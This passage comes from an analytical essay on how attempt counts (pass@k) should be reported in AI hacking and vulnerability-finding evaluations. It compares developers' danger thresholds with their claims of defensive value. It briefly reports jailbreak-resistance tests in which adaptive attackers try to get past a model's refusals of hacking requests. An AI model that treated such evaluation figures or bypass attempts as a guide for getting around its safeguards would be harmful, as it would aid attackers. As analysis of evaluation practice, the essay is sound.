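In the model, publishing a fix raises the attacker's chance of finding the bug to nearly 100%, but only machines without the update remain vulnerable. Suppose an attacker makes ten runs, each with a 1% chance of finding the bug. Without a fix, the attacker has a 9.6% chance of finding it, and every machine is vulnerable. Publishing the fix therefore reduces the expected number of machines at risk if fewer than 9.6% of them lack the update when the attack comes. For a bug with a 0.01% chance per run,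 that threshold is only 0.1%.

Defenders still have reason to fix rare bugs. Ten runs is a small search, and a bug stays in the program until someone fixes it. If attackers make 1,000 runs in total, the break-even point for the rare bug rises to 9.5%, and a better model could raise it much further. Meanwhile, the number of machines without the update keeps falling. Carlini and colleagues recommend automatic updates and want software makers to release security fixes sooner instead of holding most of them for the next scheduled release.

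The calculation also supports the kernel developers' rule. If other people's tools will find a bug on the same day, keeping the report secret protects almost nobody, and a quick public fix reveals little that attackers could not have found themselves. A fix for a flaw like the 27-year-old one in OpenBSD reveals far more, so users have more reason to install it at once.

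## What developers and evaluators report, and the case for two figures

Evaluators have never settled on a standard number of attempts. When the British and American governments' AI institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, they gave it ten attempts at each hacking task. A few months later, Anthropic gave 30 attempts to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI gave 12 to o3. If a model solves a task in 5% of its runs, the task has a 40% chance of counting as solved with ten attempts, 46% with 12 and 79% with 30. Two equally good models could therefore get quite different scores.

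### Attempt counts in 2026

Evaluators now also differ in how they combine the results of several attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, uses different rules for different benchmarks.

| Test | Model | What the evaluator reports |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (Anthropic) | Claude Mythos Preview | pass@1 |
| ExploitBench (Anthropic) | Claude Mythos Preview | Best level reached in three attempts |
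| ExploitBench (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Astra | Everything achieved in any of five attempts |
| SRE-Bench (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Astra | pass@1 and pass@4 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | GPT-6 Astra | Average success rate, and scenarios solved at least once |
| Hacking puzzles (AISI) | Claude Mythos Preview | Average success rate over five attempts |
| Zero Energy (AISI) | GPT-6.2 Astra | Number of successes in 12 attempts |

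Anthropic and OpenAI used different rules even on the same benchmark. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Automatic checks look for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. OpenAI pools five attempts at each flaw and credits every sign that appears in any of them. If one attempt shows signs A and B and another shows A and C, the flaw scores three out of 16, although neither attempt showed more than two. A flaw earns full credit if even one attempt runs the attacker's code.

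GPT-6 Astra scored 100% under this rule, even at the lowest effort setting tested, but a model can get a perfect score without succeeding on every run. A model with a 60% chance of full success per run on each of the 41 flaws would have about a two-in-three chance of a perfect score. Those failed runs may not matter to an attacker who can retry, but they would matter a great deal to one who gets a single try.

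Memory of published flaws may also have raised the score. In one task, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built another version of the test from flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. On that version, GPT-6 Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two zero-days.

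SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering test with 262 challenges, is more informative because OpenAI gives scores for two attempt counts. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 88.0% of the challenges on the first try, compared with 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With four tries, the scores were 99.2% and 68.7%. The gap between the models hardly changed in percentage points, but GPT-6 Astra had only two challenges left unsolved, while GPT-5.6 Sol had 82. If all the challenges had been equally hard for GPT-5.6 Sol, four tries would have brought it to 96%, so most of its failures were on challenges where retrying helped little. The 262 challenges come from only 19 programs, so results on some of them are probably correlated.

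Irregular's two figures for CyScenarioBench together show how many attack scenarios a model can solve and how reliably it solves them. GPT-6 Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once and had an average success rate of 59%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved six and averaged 27%. Dividing each average by the share of scenarios solved gives the success rate on the scenarios each model could solve, which is about 66% for GPT-6 Astra and 45% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model solved 50% more scenarios, and its success rate on those was nearly 50% higher. Someone who saw only the number of scenarios solved would miss the gain in reliability.

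AISI reports that Mythos Preview solved its expert-level hacking puzzles 73% of the time, averaged over five runs of up to 50 million tokens each. This average is an estimate of pass@1, so an attacker who can retry may solve a larger share of the puzzles.

Attempts can involve very different amounts of work. In the hardest of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra could direct up to 64 subagents, which are copies of itself working in parallel. One attack on a browser took 29 hours, which is up to 1,856 hours of work if all 64 subagents were busy throughout. That attack would count as one attempt, as would ten minutes of work by a single agent.

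### OpenAI's Critical threshold

These tests matter most when a developer uses them to decide what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI does this under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for capabilities that could cause severe harm. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can, without human guidance, find and exploit zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

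Because of the word "many", one success in a thousand runs at a single browser cannot meet the zero-day condition. More runs make success on that browser more likely, but it is still one system. An evaluator has to work out pass@k separately for each of a range of systems and add up the results:

expected number of systems broken = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

where pᵢ is the chance that one run breaks system i.

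Suppose a model has a 5% chance, on each run, of breaking any one of 20 hardened systems. With one run at each system, it breaks one on average, but with 60 runs at each it breaks about 19. Whether this model can exploit "many" systems depends on how many runs an attacker can afford. OpenAI's definition doesn't specify how many systems count as "many", and it doesn't limit the number of attempts or their cost.

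In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that GPT-6 Astra's early test results were strong enough that the company could not rule out the Critical level. By the model's release in September, OpenAI had concluded that it met the Critical threshold. Part of the evidence came from tests on widely used, hardened software. Experts supervised the model for safety and checked its results, but they were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer its research.

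GPT-6 Astra produced its first working browser attack after 29 hours, but the version it attacked turned out to lack some of the protections in the public release. The experts asked the model to adapt the attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. On a hardened operating system, the model found several zero-days and used one to gain higher privileges within 12 hours.

OpenAI mentions a browser and an operating system among the targets but gives no total, so readers cannot tell whether the model succeeded on two of two targets or two of twenty. In a separate internal test, GPT-6 Astra broke into 10 of 22 pieces of software similar to those in OpenAI's own systems, nearly all through zero-days, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke into one. However, GPT-6 Astra never succeeded against Irregular's fully hardened targets.

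Two detailed successes are weak evidence for "many", but the rating was still sensible. OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound because better tools or longer runs might reveal more capability. Wrongly rating a dangerous model as safe could also do far more harm than applying strict safeguards to one that didn't need them.

There is now better evidence for the condition about attacks on hardened targets. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, 2026) describes Zero Energy as a company network whose design had gone through a security review. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026). The choice of k hardly matters here, but nobody was defending the network. OpenAI has since rated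 GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical too, in a passage quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Test results for safeguards need an attempt count as well. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If ten such requests were independent, someone making all ten would have a 59% chance of getting at least one past the model. OpenAI's other safeguards, such as automatic filters, would lower that chance.

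In another test, where attackers adapt over a conversation, OpenAI gives the attacker n attempts and counts the model as successful only if it resists all n. This is all-k success, with the model as the defender. OpenAI has already accepted that a defence needs a different figure from an attack, at least when it tests its own safeguards.

### How developers claim defensive value

Claims of defensive value usually rest on totals. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra for approved defenders. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model found 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla classed as high severity, and showed that 30 known issues were worse than previously thought. The model also reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and built working exploits for 948 of them, compared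 with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol with the same tools.

The 948 exploits could help Linux developers decide which bugs to fix first, and they are also the kind of result that leads OpenAI to rate the model as Critical. But it's impossible to tell from the total how many attempts an exploit takes. The model exploited 55% of the vulnerabilities it reproduced. If it had one run at each, an attacker targeting a particular Linux bug has about an even chance of success on the first try, but if it had 50 runs at each, that chance could be much lower.

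The 81 Firefox vulnerabilities are better evidence of defensive value, because Mozilla judged their severity and soon began releasing fixes. But we cannot tell from that total how many false positives came with them or how long Mozilla spent checking. Finding 81 real bugs in 90 reports would mean 90% precision, while finding them in 900 would mean 9% and far more work for Mozilla.

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), which introduces a programme for open-source projects, states that "discovery alone does not protect users". Security engineers review the findings before maintainers see them, which adds to the total triage budget. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), published the same day, describes using models to find critical vulnerabilities and generate patches in major browsers, FreeBSD and the Linux kernel. A generated patch is not yet a fix on users' machines, however, and The Hacker News (2026)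 cites research in which models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes failed to remove a vulnerability completely or introduced a new one.

Developers can also claim defensive value in safety reports. In July, OpenAI justified broad access to GPT-5.6 partly by its finding that the model was better at discovering and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks. It said this gave defenders an opportunity that might narrow as models got better at attacking. Two months later, OpenAI rated its next major model Critical.

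Attackers also have to find bugs, so a model that is better at finding bugs than at exploiting them can help attackers as well as defenders. To show an advantage for defenders, OpenAI would have to compare complete jobs on the same budget, such as finding and fixing a bug versus finding and exploiting it.

Anthropic's dashboard for Project Glasswing includes more of the triage data, with separate counts for findings that people have reviewed, confirmed and patched. Developers' danger assessments tend to include attempt counts but little triage data. This makes the two kinds of claim hard to compare, even for the same model.

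### BountyBench puts a price on each side

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) built *BountyBench* to measure attack and defence on the same bugs. It covered 25 real software systems containing 40 vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. Each vulnerability had three tasks. In Detect, an agent had to find a vulnerability in the system and write an exploit for it without being told what to look for. In Exploit and Patch, the agent received a description of the vulnerability and had to exploit or repair it.

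To score Detect, the researchers ran the agent's exploit on the original system and on versions with known bugs repaired. If the exploit worked on the original but failed on a repaired version, it must have used the bug that the repair removed. One system, a platform called Lunary, let users delete projects that belonged to other organisations. An exploit that deleted someone else's project worked until the researchers added a check on the project's owner. This method can confirm logic errors automatically, but only when somebody already has a patch. It would not help a defender looking for unknown bugs. (Detect also accepted exploits that broke the system in an obvious way, such as by making the server unavailable.)

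Each agent had up to three attempts per task. OpenAI's Codex with the o3 model succeeded on 12.5% of the Detect tasks, worth $3,720 in rewards, and 90% of the Patch tasks, worth $14,152. Codex with the smaller o4-mini also patched 90%, but its rewards totaled $14,422, so the two agents cannot have patched exactly the same bugs. These models are long out of date, and the dollar figures are more interesting as a way to measure agents than as a forecast.

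Codex with o3 did much better at defence when it was given a description of the bug, succeeding on 90% of the Patch tasks but only 47.5% of the Exploit tasks. When the bug is unknown, an attacker is finished after Detect, because that task already includes producing a working exploit, but a defender still has to repair what the agent found. The attacker then succeeds 12.5% of the time. If the 90% repair rate also applies to these bugs, the defender succeeds about 11% of the time, and the large defensive advantage disappears.

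The reward money is also a better measure of a bug's value to defenders than to attackers. It reflects what a company was willing to pay for a report, while the same bug might be worth far more or nothing to a criminal. The total subtracts nothing for wrong answers, so it leaves out the work of triage. Zhang and colleagues note that exploits have a defensive use too. The Exploit task represents the work an organisation does to reproduce a bug report, which is part of triage. An agent that does this task well could save defenders time as well as help attackers.

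### A larger budget for attack and for defence

Besides the hacking tests discussed earlier, Kassianik and colleagues gave models a defensive task. The models searched a fictional company's logs to investigate two incidents, a defaced website and a ransomware attack. The task had 31 questions, worth 10,300 points in total.

Raising DeepSeek V4 Flash's limit from $0.80 to $2.10 per run increased its success rate on the hacking puzzles from 76.1% to 86.4%. On the investigations, raising the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 increased its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, although the model made about 11% more tool calls. Kassianik and colleagues conclude that investigation depends more on searching the logs well than on spending more.

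That may be right, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. The defensive test began at the limit where the attack test ended, so the model may already have made most of its gains. The increase of 0.9 percentage points is also small, equal to roughly one more correct answer across three rounds of 31 questions.

The scoring rules also differed. On the hacking puzzles, a model could submit three answers without penalty. In the investigations, each wrong answer revealed a hint that reduced the points available for a later correct answer. The defensive score therefore penalized false positives, which would make retries less valuable even if the two tasks had been equally hard. Some models could also answer many of the public investigation questions without looking at the logs, presumably from memory, and a larger budget does not help on those questions.

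Most importantly, investigating a break-in is a different job from finding bugs. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested agents on finding and repairing planted vulnerabilities, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 67.1% of tasks with one run and 79.2% with four. Defenders can gain a lot from retries when they can recognise success.

Kassianik and colleagues' results are better evidence that one score cannot represent both attack and defense. GPT-5.5 did best on the hacking puzzles, with 94.1%, but scored 81.0% on the investigations, while Claude Opus 4.8 did best on the investigations, with 93.9%, but solved 76.2% of the puzzles. GPT-5.6 Sol refused most of the hacking runs and scored 9.4% on them, but it scored 91.4% on the investigations, so its attack score would have greatly understated its defensive value.

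### The case for separate figures

A low pass@1 can make a dangerous model look safe. If a model exploits a browser flaw in only 2% of its runs, an attacker with a copy of the browser has an 87% chance of at least one success in a hundred runs.

The same 87% could mislead defenders, who may have to read many reports to find the correct one. In Heelan's first search of the Linux file-sharing code, almost four in five reports were wrong.

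The two claims also differ in which mistakes do the most harm. When assessing danger, the worse mistake is to set the figure too low, because the developer might then release the model with weak safeguards. It therefore makes sense to assume an attacker with plenty of money and good tools. A claim of defensive value is more harmful if the figure is too high, because maintainers might then accept more reports than they can handle. That calls for cautious assumptions about precision and staff time, which a single figure cannot combine with generous assumptions about the attacker.

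### The case against

The choice of k is arbitrary. Evaluators have used 3, 4, 5, 10, 12 and 30, and none corresponds to a natural limit on what an attacker can do. A developer can also count many attempts as one by running them as subagents within a single run. If the rule were "pass@10 for danger, pass@1 for defence", a developer could choose the size of a run to suit the result it wanted. A limit in dollars is harder to manipulate, although someone still has to choose it.

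Reporting two figures also lets a developer quote selectively, for example by giving pass@1 to reassure regulators and pass@100 to impress customers. Requiring a single figure would not remove this risk, because the developer could still choose which one to publish. Selective quoting is much harder when developers publish both figures together, calculated from the same data, and state the number of runs.

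A more fundamental objection is that attackers and defenders do not always need different measures. A browser's developers can retry as cheaply as an attacker when they have a crash detector to check the results. Meanwhile, an attacker on a closely watched network may get only one or two tries. The right measure depends on who checks the results and what a failure costs, as in these examples:

| Conditions | Attacker | Defender | Useful figure |
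|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic checker, harmless failures | Searches a private copy of a browser for memory errors | Searches the same browser before release | Success within a budget |
| People check each result | Looks for logic errors in a copy of some business software | Reads reports of logic errors | Real bugs per hour of checking |
| Few tries, costly failures | Attacks a closely watched network | Lets a model change live software without review | pass@1 or all-k success |

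Even in the first row, the attacker needs only one usable bug, while the developers must find and fix many. But both can use results from repeated runs, so it would be wrong to measure the defender by pass@1 alone.

Given this objection, pass@k should not be assigned to attackers and pass@1 to defenders as a rule. There is still a case for separate figures, as long as each is reported with the conditions under which it holds.

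### Publishing the whole curve

Evaluators could publish how success grows with spending, together with the triage data, instead of choosing one or two values of k. Readers could then find the point that matches their own budget.

In a hypothetical example, each run costs $10 and has a 1% chance of producing a working exploit, which an automatic checker confirms. On average, every two runs also produce one finding for people to check. Each finding takes two hours to check, 30% of findings are real, and none are duplicates. The defender has 100 hours for checking.

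| Spending on runs | Attacker's chance of an exploit | Findings | Real bugs the defender can confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 9.6% | 5 | 1.5 |
| $1,000 | 63% | 50 | 15 |
| $10,000 | more than 99.9% | 500 | 15 |

Raising spending from $1,000 to $10,000 makes the attacker nearly certain to succeed but doesn't help the defender, who ran out of time at 50 findings. With 200 hours, the defender could confirm 30 bugs at the highest spending level, but only 15 at $1,000. Readers could not work this out from pass@100 alone or from the 30% precision alone.

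Developers already publish parts of such curves. OpenAI plots GPT-6 Astra's success on ExploitGym, the exploit-building benchmark, against the tokens the model writes. OpenAI limits tokens but not time, whereas Anthropic's earlier test of Mythos Preview allowed two hours per task. The two companies also used slightly different sets of tasks. The 48.5% that Bot Mutiny gives for GPT-6 Cyber on this benchmark is therefore not directly comparable with Mythos Preview's 17%. A curve would remove the difference in compute, but the tasks and tools would still have to match.

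Curves are expensive to produce for the hardest tests. Running a hacking puzzle a hundred times may cost a few hundred dollars, but few evaluators could afford to run a 41-hour browser attack with 64 subagents that many times. For such tests, reporting every attempt, including the failures, and the total cost is more realistic. Evaluators may also need to withhold the names of targets with unpatched bugs, but they can still publish the number of runs and successes for each one.

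The defender's part of the curve is harder to measure because it depends on people and software as well as the model. The gap between the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard and the 24% at curl showed this. A developer cannot honestly advertise one precision for all software, but it can report results from particular projects and let other defenders judge how similar their own code is.

A policy like OpenAI's also needs a cut-off, because with only a curve, the company could look at the results first and then decide what "many" means. The company could, for example, treat a model as Critical if it can exploit at least five of 20 named hardened systems for under $10,000 each. Any such numbers would be somewhat arbitrary, but outsiders could check whether the company had followed them.

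### What each claim would have to state

A danger assessment would have to state how many targets the evaluator tried, what protections they had and what counted as a success. It would also need the number of runs and successes on each target, the limit on each run (including any subagents) and the total cost with failures included. Readers would need to know whether people helped, whether the safeguards were on, and whether a failed attempt could have alerted anyone. An assessment might read like this, with invented numbers:

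*With safeguards off and no human help, the model made ten runs at each of 20 hardened systems that nobody was monitoring. It produced a working exploit in 18 of the 200 runs, on six different systems. The runs cost $72,000 in total.*

From these three sentences, readers can work out that the average pass@1 was 9%, that 30% of the systems were broken into at least once, and that the cost was $4,000 per success. They can also work out that ten straight failures on a system are compatible with a success rate of up to 26% per run, so an attacker with more money might well break into some of the other 14.

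A claim of defensive value would have to name the software and give the number of findings sent, how many were real and distinct, and who made that judgement. It would also need the hours people spent checking, the number of fixes released and installed, and the time that had passed since the reports. For example:

*A $20,000 search of one project produced 200 reports. Its maintainers spent 400 hours checking them and judged 80 to be distinct vulnerabilities. Six months later, they had released fixes for 50, and 70% of users had installed them.*

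Precision here is 40%, counting duplicates as wasted reports. At the hourly rate in the Contrast Security example, the checking cost about $28,800, which brings the total to about $980 per released fix, excluding time spent writing the fixes. If the maintainers had only 200 hours for checking, they would probably confirm about 40 vulnerabilities, and a search half the size might have been just as useful to them.
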